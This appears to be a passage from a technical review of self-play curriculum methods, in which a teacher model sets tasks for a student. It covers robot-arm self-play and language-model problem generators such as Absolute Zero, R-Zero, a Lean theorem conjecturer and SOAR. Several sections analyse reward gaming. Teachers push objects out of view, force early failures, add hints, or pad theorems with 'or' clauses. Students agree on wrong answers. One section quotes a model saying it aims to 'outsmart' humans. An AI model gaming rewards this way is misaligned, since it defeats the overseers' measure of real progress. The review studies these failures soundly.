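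Self-play can also teach the student a habit that hurts it on its eventual task. In a maze with a light switch, that task always began in the dark, so the student had to learn to turn the light on. When practice usually began with the light on, the teacher learned to turn it off and the student learned to turn it back on, as the task required. When it usually began with the light off, the same game taught the student to leave the maze dark. Self-play helped less the more practice favoured the wrong habit. The teacher's reward did not depend on the eventual task, so the teacher had no incentive to correct this.

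Despite these problems, the curriculum was often useful. In one maze run, the teacher at first touched no objects, then one, and later two and three, while a teacher that acted at random never touched more than one. In swimming, students with self-play earned reward sooner than students trained with the best exploration methods of the time, though both finished at about the same level. These comparisons count only the student's attempts at the eventual task, not its attempts during self-play, so they make the method look more efficient than it is if simulation takes a lot of time or compute.

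### Alice and Bob with a robot arm

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, used the game to train a simulated robot arm. The teacher had 100 steps to move the one or two blocks on the table. The student then started from the original layout and had up to 200 steps per object to copy the result. It had to place every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. Each episode contained up to five goals.

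Having the teacher go first doesn't guarantee a useful goal here. The teacher can leave the blocks alone, and the student then succeeds by doing nothing, or it can knock one off the table, which may be hard to copy exactly. It can also push an object out of the arm's reach or the camera's view. Plappert and colleagues therefore added rules, and the teacher's rewards were as follows.

| Where the teacher leaves the objects | Student fails | Student succeeds |
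|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved, or something fell off | 0, and the episode ends | 0, and the episode ends |
| Outside the area the arm can reach and the camera can see | 3 | −2 |
| Anywhere else on the table | 6 | 1 |

The penalty for leaving the area doesn't fully remove the incentive to do so. If the student fails a fraction f of ordinary goals, such a goal gives the teacher an average reward of 1 + 5f. An out-of-area goal that the student always fails gives 3, which is more when f is below 0.4. So once the student solves over 60% of ordinary goals, the teacher would get more reward by pushing objects out of the area. This incentive is inferred from the reward table, not from observed behaviour.

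The five-goal episode also rewards the teacher for making the student fail early. Once the student fails, it gets no more turns in that episode and all later goals count as failures, so even a trivial goal earns the teacher 6. Ignoring the small discount, a teacher whose student fails at the first goal can collect 6 five times, or 30. If the student fails only at the fifth, the teacher gets four rewards of 1 and one of 6, or 10. The teacher gets credit across all five goals, but the student's parameters stay fixed until the episode ends, so this credit doesn't cover the student's learning.

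The students still learned a lot. Plappert and colleagues tested them on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks, using goals they had designed by hand and kept out of training. A student trained directly on a mixture of these tasks made no progress. A student trained with the fullest of three hand-made curricula still couldn't lift or stack. The self-play student learned all four skills. The teacher also invented behaviors of its own, including lifting several blocks at once and building a tower that it steadied with a joint of the arm.

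In experiments with two blocks, Plappert and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different stages of training. A given student solved later teachers' goals less often, and later students solved more of the goals set by a given teacher. The second result matters more for judging the curriculum, because a teacher could produce the first just by finding goals that nobody can copy. In 20% of training games, each learner faced an older version of its opponent, which helped the student keep its earlier skills.

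In a larger experiment with up to ten objects of varied shapes, a single student could do tasks it had never practised, such as setting a table and arranging chess pieces. It still had difficulty trapping rolling balls and building stacks of more than three blocks.

All of this depended on the student copying the teacher. When the student failed a goal, it also trained to imitate the actions the teacher had used to reach it. Without this step, the student failed every block task. Copying helps because the student may never find a solution by itself, which is the same problem that held back the protagonist in car racing. The teacher's demonstrations aren't always good, since it may have reached a state by accident. Plappert and colleagues therefore excluded demonstrations of goals that the student could already solve. When they left those in, learning to flip blocks became noticeably less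 stable.

### Copying the stronger student and keeping the teacher varied

Mediratta and colleagues borrowed the idea for PAIRED, where the antagonist can serve as the demonstrator. At regular intervals during the protagonist's training, they added a penalty for differences between its action probabilities and the antagonist's. In another version, the antagonist also copied the protagonist.

They also addressed a different failure, the loss of variety in the teacher's levels. A teacher that sees a reward only after finishing a level can settle on a narrow set of designs before it has tried many others. The usual measure of variety is the entropy of the teacher's choices,

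H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. A teacher that picks among 100 grid squares with equal probability has an entropy of 4.6. If it puts 90% of the probability on one square and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.8. In mazes the entropy of PAIRED's teacher collapsed before training was over, and in one of the two maze settings its mazes had fewer and fewer walls. An entropy bonus adds H, multiplied by a small weight, to the quantity that training maximizes. PAIRED's standard settings had given this bonus a weight of zero.

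The table compares the repairs. The racing figures are average returns on the 20 test tracks, and the maze figures are average solve rates on 12 test mazes. The maze columns differ in how many blocks the training mazes could contain.

| Method | Racing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Protagonist copies antagonist | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
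| Students copy each other | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Bonus, protagonist copies antagonist | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Bonus, students copy each other | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Selection rule (PLR or ACCEL) | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The entropy bonus accounted for most of the improvement. In racing, it raised the average return from 26 to 498 without any copying, and the tracks became more complex again. Copying alone helped much less in racing and did not help at all in the 25-block mazes. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the two students in those mazes were already about equally good, so neither could learn much from the other. Mutual copying may also hurt PAIRED by making the students more alike, which shrinks the gap from which the teacher learns.

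The racing result also bears on the question of sabotage. A protagonist that drives very poorly on round tracks becomes competent when the only change is a bonus for variety, which is consistent with a student that was stuck because it explored too little. But the students received the bonus as well as the teacher, so these figures can't separate the benefit of more varied tracks from the benefit of a protagonist that tries more things.

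Mediratta and colleagues used three of the 20 test tracks to choose their settings. The comparison hardly changes without those three: the best repair averages about 639 and PLR about 525. In mazes, the repaired teacher came close to the selection rules but did not match them. However, in the last column, ACCEL's students had 400 million steps of experience and PAIRED's had 250 million.

### Changing who gains from a failure

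Copying and entropy bonuses leave PAIRED's reward as it was. Other repairs change the reward itself.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, were concerned about an antagonist that gets stuck. The protagonist then has no reason to become better than the antagonist, and the teacher has no way to push it further. Their students learned to fill in forms and book flights on websites that the teacher assembled from 40 standard parts, such as text boxes and menus. They let whichever student did better on a website count as the antagonist and rewarded the teacher with

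max(R_A, R_B) − ½(R_A + R_B)

where R_A and R_B are the two returns. This simplifies to ½|R_A − R_B|, half the distance between the students, whichever is ahead.

Plain PAIRED failed to learn in this setting, and the flexible version did considerably better. Gur and colleagues attributed PAIRED's failure to the two students having similar returns early in training, which makes the regret tiny. The new formula also gives a small reward when returns are close, so that can't be the whole explanation. A better explanation may be that chance differences no longer cancel. Suppose two identical students each make one attempt at a website, with solve rate p and returns of 1 or 0. The plain difference averages zero on every website. The two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the teacher's flexible reward averages p(1 − p), which is highest for websites of medium difficulty.

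Gur and colleagues' second change adjusted the size of the websites. At each design step, the teacher could add a part or skip. A new term made skipping more likely when the better student's return was negative and less likely when it was positive. This helped both the plain and the flexible versions. With both changes, students succeeded more than 80% of the time at the easiest level of the test websites.

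The flexible reward might not have helped the driver, though. With returns of 0.9 and 0.1 on the round track, the teacher still earns 0.4 for keeping one student there, compared with 0.25 for the winding track. The flexible reward also did not help in the original PAIRED experiments. Mediratta and colleagues later tried it with random edits in place of a trained teacher, and in mazes it did worse than ordinary PAIRED with the entropy bonus.

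Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, removed the profit from failure altogether. Their teacher names a square in a grid world, and the student has to reach it or change what is on it. If the student takes t⁺ steps, the teacher's reward is

+α if the student succeeds and t⁺ ≥ t\*

−β if it succeeds sooner or never succeeds

where α and β are positive numbers and t\* is an effort threshold. A goal behind a solid wall now costs the teacher β every time. If s is the chance that the student gets there after at least t\* steps, the teacher expects αs − β(1 − s), which is positive only if s is greater than β/(α + β). With α equal to β, the student has to succeed, with effort, more than half the time.

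A fixed threshold would either keep rewarding the same goals or eventually become impossible to meet, depending on the size of the world. Campero and colleagues therefore raise t\* by one step whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row and takes longer than the threshold on each. The teacher still gains something from a poor student, because a roundabout route to a nearby goal can take long enough to earn the teacher a reward. But the student's reward falls with every step, so its training discourages roundabout routes.

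In tests on six difficult tasks involving keys, doors and obstacles, AMIGO was the only method that earned any of the environment's own reward on some of the hardest. The threshold accounts for only part of this result, because the full method also had entropy bonuses and an extra reward for choosing squares whose contents change between episodes, and the teacher shared in the reward when the student completed the real task.

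Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, kept the gap between two students as the reward but gave each student a teacher of its own. For a goal g, the teachers earn

teacher A: R_A(g) − R_B(g)

teacher B: R_B(g) − R_A(g)

Whatever one teacher gains, the other loses. In each round both students attempt both goals, and each student starts with the goal from the teacher that profits from its success. Du and colleagues were worried that the students' abilities would drift apart and that students would forget what they had learned. Suppose student A scores 0.8 on a goal and student B scores 0.3, so teacher A earns 0.5 for proposing it. If student A forgets the goal and drops to 0.2, teacher A would lose 0.1 by proposing it, so it stops. With only one teacher, the goal might then disappear from the curriculum just when student A needs it. But teacher B now earns 0.1 for the same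 goal, so it has a reason to bring it back.

The teachers also store past goals with the gap on each one. These records go out of date as the students change, so Du and colleagues refresh them after every round using the students' predictions of their returns. In a toy test, the teacher had to find a single moving peak in a flat landscape. It succeeded with the refreshed records and lagged behind without them. An entropy bonus keeps the goals varied here too.

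The students learned to navigate, walk, throw a ball and pick up blocks in simulation. On goals outside the training range, they did better than students trained with random goals, by asymmetric self-play with copying, or by a goal generator that aims for medium difficulty. None of those comparisons tests two teachers against one, so they don't show how much the second teacher contributed.

A second teacher may not help much once a student has fallen far behind. On the round track, the teacher on the weaker driver's side would earn 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. It would earn zero on a track that neither student can drive, which is the best it can do if its student is worse everywhere else. The friendly teacher then has an incentive to set impossible tasks. The formula implies this, but it may not happen in practice, because the entropy bonus encourages the teacher to set other goals too. Du and colleagues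 found that their method still worked when some of the goals were impossible to reach.

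## Language models rewarded for setting problems of the right difficulty

A maze simulator can detect whether the student has reached the goal, but a mathematics problem has no simulator, so a language model acting as the teacher needs another way to decide which answers are correct. The rest of the loop is much the same, and the student's solve rate on each problem determines the teacher's reward. The teacher and student are often the same model given two prompts, one to write a new problem and the other to solve it.

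### Puzzles that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter to supply the answers. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The student has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a few examples and a hint. For the first two tasks, the teacher (the "proposer") writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system accepts a puzzle only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of forbidden packages and gives the same output on two runs.

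The student attempts each puzzle eight times. The teacher's reward, like the score in *Frontier Learning*, is 1 minus the solve rate, or zero if the student never succeeds. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns the most, 0.875. This reward measures difficulty, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as a measure of expected improvement. The teacher would receive the same reward for a given solve rate even if the student never learned.

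One set of weights plays both roles, and training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The strongest version with 7 billion parameters improved its combined average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, although the earlier models had trained on problems collected by people. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on programs.

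Training the teacher accounts for only part of the improvement. On a related model that started at 39.8, the full method reached 46.8, while a version that prompted the model for puzzles but trained it only to solve them reached 45.4.

Some of the teacher's habits affected how useful the puzzles were. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from the teacher's programs, the student did significantly worse. They suggest that the comments contained hints that made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. The reward favours such hints because a puzzle the student never solves earns no reward. In another trial, they asked the teacher to build new programs from earlier ones. It often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, which added no difficulty.

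In these experiments, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote, while planning a puzzle, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight of such systems.

The passage is very weak evidence about what goals the model had learned. The model had been told to write a puzzle that demands deep reasoning, in a prompt that described the puzzle as an IQ test for a "test subject" and listed difficulty among the criteria. A plan to baffle the solver restates those instructions in florid language. Zhao and colleagues print one of several examples they noticed, and they don't compare it with what the untrained model writes under the same prompt. The passage led only to another puzzle.

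### Answers by majority vote

Most subjects have no interpreter that can work out the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote among the student's own answers instead. The teacher (the "challenger") and the student start as separate copies of one model, and each round goes as follows:

1. The teacher trains for five steps while the student stays frozen.
2. The teacher writes 8,000 new questions. The student answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key.
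3. The algorithm keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the key.
4. The student trains on those questions for 15 steps.

If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the teacher's reward is

1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. A five-to-five split earns 1, eight matching answers earn 0.4, and complete agreement earns nothing. The share a measures agreement, and it equals the solve rate only when the most common answer is right.

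Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained teacher, the score reached 45.0, so training the teacher accounted for about two thirds of the gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share was about a third.

The answer keys became less reliable as training went on. Huang and colleagues checked them by having two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, answer the same questions. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with mathematics averages from a separate comparison.

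| Round | Keys correct, judged by GPT-4o | Keys correct, judged by Gemini | Student's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 |

The two judges agree on the direction of the change, though not on the level. The questions became harder, which partly explains the change. The student from the first round solved 59% of that round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. The teacher's reward probably contributes too, because the student's answers differ from one another on badly worded questions as well as on hard ones, and the vote is least reliable on both. A wrong answer key rewards the student for repeating its most common mistake.

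Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong keys fully explain the decline in the fourth round. Their smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its keys were still correct, while the model in the table kept improving when only 49% were. They suspect that a model also loses variety when it trains only on its own output. A version in which teacher and student shared one set of weights did worse, peaking after the first round. By the fourth, only about a third of its keys were correct.

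### Equal solve rates, unequal lessons

Even with perfect answer keys, the solve rate can't tell the teacher whether a problem is worth practising. Suppose a student gets each of these right half the time:

- Problem A: What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?
- Problem B: Is the 1,000th decimal digit of π odd or even?

On problem A, half the attempts pair up the numbers (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on) and get 5,050. The others add the numbers one at a time and make mistakes at different points. Training reinforces the pairing method, which works for any sum of this kind. On problem B, the student can't calculate the digit and guesses. Training reinforces the lucky guess, so the student will get this question right next time but do no better on any other digit. Suppose practice on A raises the student's score on similar problems from 0.5 to 0.7, while practice on B leaves it at 0.5.

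| Measure | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*'s reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *R-Zero*'s reward | 1 | 1 |
| Gain on similar problems | 0.2 | 0 |

Both problems have one definite answer that a computer can check, so checking the answers doesn't separate them either.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises this objection to *R-Zero*'s reward when describing a system that learns to use tools on images. A student's uncertainty about a question doesn't show whether the question calls for a tool, or whether solving it would make the student better at using one. The improvement reward in SOAR and the gradient comparison in CompassPlay are attempts to measure how much a question helps the student improve.

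Solve rates are still attractive because they are fairly quick to measure, at least for short problems. But repairing a bug in a large program can take a student tens of minutes per attempt. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small classifier to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a task's solve rate would fall within a target range. They used its prediction as the teacher's reward. The share of software tasks in the range rose from 9.8% to 19.6%.

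However, a teacher trained against one fixed classifier drifted towards a single topic. Using the lowest score from several classifiers reduced the drift and kept most of the gain. These percentages measure how many tasks had the intended difficulty, not what a student learned from them.

### A teacher that drifted into convoluted theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training for much longer than earlier studies had and measured whether the teacher's problems helped the student prove more of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. The theorems ranged from school to undergraduate mathematics and were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The researchers had removed theorems that earlier provers solved easily, and many that were false because of errors in translating them into Lean.

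Teacher, student and a third role, the judge, all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the student attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem it had never proved, the teacher (the "conjecturer") wrote one simpler, related theorem, and the student attempted that eight times too. The teacher's reward was the product of two scores:

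reward = difficulty score × judge's score

The difficulty score was 1 − s, where s was the student's solve rate on the new theorem. But the score was zero if the student never solved the theorem or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch.

The judge (the "guide") rated how relevant the new theorem was to the unproved one, from 0 to 5, and how complex its conclusion was, from 0 to 4. It also marked whether the theorem had assumptions it didn't need. Its score was

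relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 if no assumption is redundant, otherwise 0)

with a minimum of zero. A complexity of 3 or 4 set the whole score to zero. A relevant theorem (4) with a fairly simple conclusion (1) and no redundant assumptions would score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If its conclusion instead joined several unrelated claims with "or", it would score zero.

Bailey and colleagues wrote these rules after noting what was wrong with the teacher's theorems in a long trial run. The judge stayed frozen, so the student and teacher could not change its standards.

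Without the judge, the teacher's theorems gradually became longer and stranger. Over 80% came to have "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. The student could prove more of these theorems than of those written with the judge, so it had more material to train on, but it proved fewer of the original 3,323. This is a degenerate curriculum, one whose tasks earn the teacher reward but teach the student little.

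A simple case suggests why the teacher might be rewarded for joining statements with "or". Suppose the student can always prove statement P, so the teacher gets no reward for posing P alone. The teacher then adds two false statements, Q and R, and asks for a proof of "Q or R or P". Proving P is still enough, but the student has to recognise which part to prove. If it picks one at random, its solve rate falls to a third and the teacher gets a difficulty score of two thirds. The theorem is now harder but contains no more useful mathematics. This explanation is inferred from the reward. It doesn't require the teacher to plan ahead, because the teacher is rewarded for the convoluted theorem immediately.

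Bailey and colleagues compared several versions of the teacher:

| Teacher | Result on the original theorems |
|---|---|
| Trained, sees unproved theorems, with judge | Best throughout training |
| Trained, sees unproved theorems, no judge | Second |
| Frozen, sees unproved theorems | Third, but better than no teacher |
| Trained, does not see unproved theorems, no judge | No better than no teacher |

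The frozen teacher did not drift, but the student soon learned to prove most of its theorems, so fewer of them were useful. Training the teacher helped it keep up with the student, even when it could exploit the reward. The last teacher wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help the student at all with the original set. Theorems of suitable difficulty were useful only when the teacher also had access to what the student was trying to prove.

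The judge's contribution is harder to measure. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems each version would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, the typical variation when they refitted one curve to random halves of its data. Since both figures are estimates, the 1.6-point gap is at best weak evidence that the judge helps. Stronger evidence is that the version with the judge was ahead throughout the actual run.

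After about 200 rounds, the full method had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, nearly a hundred times the size. This comparison favours the small model, which had trained on these theorems. Its total also includes every theorem it had ever proved, over about 1,600 attempts at each, while the large model had four attempts. Extra attempts don't fully explain the result, since sampling repeatedly from the untrained small model did worse. The full method also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the student never proved when it trained without a teacher, although the full method had made about twice as many attempts by then.

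The student's training method also mattered. With a widely used type of algorithm, the student's attempts to prove a given theorem became almost identical, so it succeeded either every time or never. Neither outcome gives the teacher a reward, so the teacher stopped improving, and the final result was about the same as with no teacher.

### What enters the training pool

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to rewards and too little to which tasks the system accepts. Its experiments use a set-up close to that of *Absolute Zero*. One 4-billion-parameter model writes Python programs and predicts their outputs. A filter, called the "gate", admits a program to the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, the pool accepts anything in a readable format.

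They also varied the student's and teacher's rewards. The student was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The teacher's reward was 1 minus the student's solve rate, and the answer key for the solve rate was either Python's output or whatever output the teacher claimed. The table gives the final accuracy at predicting outputs. The last column comes from a second version of the experiment in a small artificial language. Before training, the model scored 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

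| Filter | Teacher's answer key | Student's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python's output | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python's output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Teacher's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python's output | Correct output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Teacher's claim | Correct output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python's output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
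| Off | Teacher's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(In the second version, the interpreter for the small language takes the place of Python.)

The model learned well under every reward when the filter was on, even when the student's reward did not refer to the truth. Without the filter, accuracy on Python fell almost to zero under every reward.

Results from the small language help to explain why. It has 15 operations and its programs always output a single whole number, so their outputs can't be ambiguous. In this language, students rewarded for correct outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. This suggests that the two rewards fail for different reasons. A student rewarded for agreement can earn full reward in either language by giving the same wrong answer every time. A student rewarded for correct outputs fails only in Python, where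 the unfiltered pool fills with programs whose outputs no student can predict, because they depend on things like the order in which Python stores a set.

The results in the small language are less precise because each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between 0.50 and 0.58 could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 0.53 to about 0.6 with the filter on is also fairly modest.

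Surprisingly, when the filter was off and the student was rewarded for agreement, the student collapsed sooner with a teacher that had access to Python's true outputs than with one that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that the better-informed teacher concentrated on clean, well-structured programs. The student could settle on a shared answer to these more quickly, and its reward did not favour correct answers.

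This finding concerns speed, since both students ended near zero, and it may be specific to Python. In the small language, the better-informed teacher's student finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. With the filter on, the same combination of rewards did no harm.

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through, using the version in which the teacher relied on its own claims and the student was rewarded for agreement. When 5% got through, the gap between the student's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at 20%, but 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over a wider set of tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

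In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 when the filter was strict throughout. But the same 5% had done almost no damage when it was present from the start, so some of this difference may be due to variation between runs.

Even under a strict filter, progress eventually stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the teacher's programs entered the pool, and the student had exhausted those already in it. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the teacher's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty rather than to the filter. When they let through up to 20% of the rejected programs, the share entering the pool stayed about the same. That share rose only when they let through more, and at those settings training had already collapsed.

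### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering decides whether this kind of training remains stable, and that no reward they tried could replace it. The size of the effect supports this conclusion. Removing the filter took Python accuracy from about 0.7 to nearly zero, while changing the rewards with the filter on moved it by 0.04. Bailey and colleagues' comparison of teachers shows no effect close to the size of the filter's.

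But Pu and colleagues tested only a narrow range of rewards. All the teachers earned 1 minus the solve rate, and as Pu and colleagues write the formula, a task that the student never solves earns the full amount. The minimax adversary has the same incentive, and an unpredictable Python program satisfies it as well as a walled-off goal does. *Absolute Zero*'s reward gives zero for a task that the student never solves, but Pu and colleagues did not test that reward with the filter off, nor did they test one that included a quality judge. Their results show that correct answer keys can't make up for a bad pool, but not whether a different reward could.

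*R-Zero* also tested training without a filter, and the damage was milder. Without the filter, which removes questions with too much or too little agreement, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4, still well above the untrained model's 42.6. But almost all of the improvement on tests of general reasoning disappeared. The two results don't contradict each other, because *R-Zero*'s filter selects by agreement instead of by execution and its training was short. They suggest that the damage depends on how bad the unfiltered tasks are.

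In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, Lean already served as the filter. It never accepts a false proof, and the student trained only on proofs it had accepted. Without the judge, training remained stable in Pu and colleagues' sense, and the student still did better than with no teacher. But the curriculum deteriorated, because a theorem can be true, provable and suitably difficult while being useless for anything else. The judge helped by changing the teacher's reward. It did not remove any theorems from the student's training, so its benefit can't have come from stricter filtering.

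The two papers therefore suggest that filtering out invalid tasks comes first, since a student can't learn from tasks without a definite answer. Once every task is valid, the teacher's reward and the information the teacher receives affect whether the tasks are worth practising. A useful further test would use the judge only to discard theorems, without letting its verdicts affect the teacher's reward. If that worked as well as including the judge in the reward, filtering would matter more than Bailey and colleagues' results suggest.

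Developers can combine the two, and Pu and colleagues describe the judge as compatible with their filter. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that rewarding medium difficulty alone encourages a teacher to write unsolvable or badly posed tasks. They multiply that reward by 1 if a task passes a set of validity checks and by 0 if it fails, so an invalid task earns the teacher no reward and is not used to train the student.

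Judging quality is harder to automate than checking validity, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the student improves. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen judge won't be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognise theorems that soon lead to a proof of the original theorem. *J-Zero* (2026) already trains a judge alongside the teacher and student, using a fixed set of example preferences.

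## Language models rewarded for a student's measured improvement

A developer can train a student on a problem and measure how much the student improves, instead of asking a judge whether the problem looks useful. SOAR, introduced in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach. Its goal was to improve a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts at each. Training directly on such problems achieves little, because there are hardly any successes to reinforce. SOAR's teacher therefore writes other problems, which are meant to help the student learn to solve the hard ones.

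### A trial run for every set of problems

Teacher and student start as copies of the same model. The hard problems come from three collections of competition mathematics, called MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench, and Sundaram and colleagues set aside half of each for the final test. One step of the teacher's training goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, which the algorithm divides into four sets of 64.
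2. A copy of the student trains on each set for ten updates, with eight problems per update. The algorithm does this four times for each set, because a single short training run is noisy.
3. The original student and all the trained copies attempt the same 64 hard problems. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the original.
4. The teacher trains on these rewards. Every problem in a set gets the same reward.
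5. The algorithm discards the trained copies, so the next step starts from the original student again.

The teacher is never shown a hard problem, and the reward is its only feedback. Its prompt is the same at every step and asks for an original, challenging problem on a topic such as algebra or geometry.

If the student always returned to its starting point, the teacher would only learn to teach a beginner, so SOAR has a promotion rule. When the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, one of the trained copies becomes the new student, and later rewards measure improvement over that copy. The algorithm chooses a copy with a middling result from the set with the highest reward, so that the choice doesn't depend on one lucky run. The 0.01 threshold is low, equivalent to an average gain of about two thirds of a correct answer out of 64.

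Sundaram and colleagues call the problems in the winning sets "promotion questions." A 200-step run requires 3,200 short rounds of student training and finds at most a few hundred of these questions.

### What SOAR's students gained

To test the problems, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. Each student then had 32 attempts at every hard problem in the test half. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once, with the standard deviation across runs.

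| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Also 128 problems from a difficulty-rewarded teacher | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| Also 128 problems from SOAR's trained teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Also the promotion questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| Also 128 real problems from MATH | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |

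The first row can be above zero even though the model had failed all of these problems 128 times, because its true solve rate on a problem may be low rather than zero. For example, if the rate is one in 400, the model has about a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row and about an 8% chance of at least one success in 32 new attempts. Sundaram and colleagues give a similar explanation. The problems also stay hard after training. With one attempt instead of 32, the promotion questions raised the solve rate on MATH from 0.5% to 1.7%.

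The results for the promotion questions are slightly inflated, because they come from two runs per collection that had several promotions. The row for the trained teacher is more reliable, because it covers four separately trained teachers per collection, which had reached different numbers of promotions, and the scores are almost the same. Scores also rose on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teachers, from 6.9% to 10.6% with promotion questions found on MATH and to 12.0% with those found on HARP.

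SOAR outperformed direct training but used far more computation. A SOAR run took about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, while training one ordinary student took about 100. Giving the directly trained student four times as many attempts per problem raised its score on MATH to only 12.4%. It isn't clear that direct training would have benefited from even more computation, since its test scores declined late in training.

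The difficulty-rewarded teacher had the same reward as the teacher in *Absolute Zero*, averaged over each set of 64 problems. Sundaram and colleagues trained three of these teachers. One wrote problems from which students made little or no progress on any of the three collections, while at least one of the other two produced very good curricula. The low average in the table therefore reflects unreliability more than uniformly poor teaching, though three teachers are too few to tell how often one would fail this way. The teachers' average reward rose smoothly, with no sign of the failure.

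An untrained teacher could also write useful problems. Some of its students did as well as the students of SOAR's trained teacher, but on MATH the results varied more from run to run. Training seems to have made the teacher write good problems more often without giving it a new ability. It did not make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself.

### Useful problems with wrong answers

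SOAR requires the teacher's problems to have the right format and an answer that a program can read as mathematics, but it does not check whether the answer is correct. Sundaram and colleagues later had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review samples of the problems. The table also gives the Vendi score, a measure of diversity that is roughly the number of distinct kinds of question in a sample of 128.

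| Source of problems | Makes sense and can be solved | Answer also correct | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Difficulty-rewarded teacher | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR's trained teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Promotion questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

Only about a third of the promotion questions had fully correct answers, yet students learned more from them than from the difficulty-rewarded teacher's more accurate problems. One promotion question asked for the value of x in the equation f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) and gave the answer as 2, although the equation only defines a function. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a student stuck on hard problems, the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct answers.

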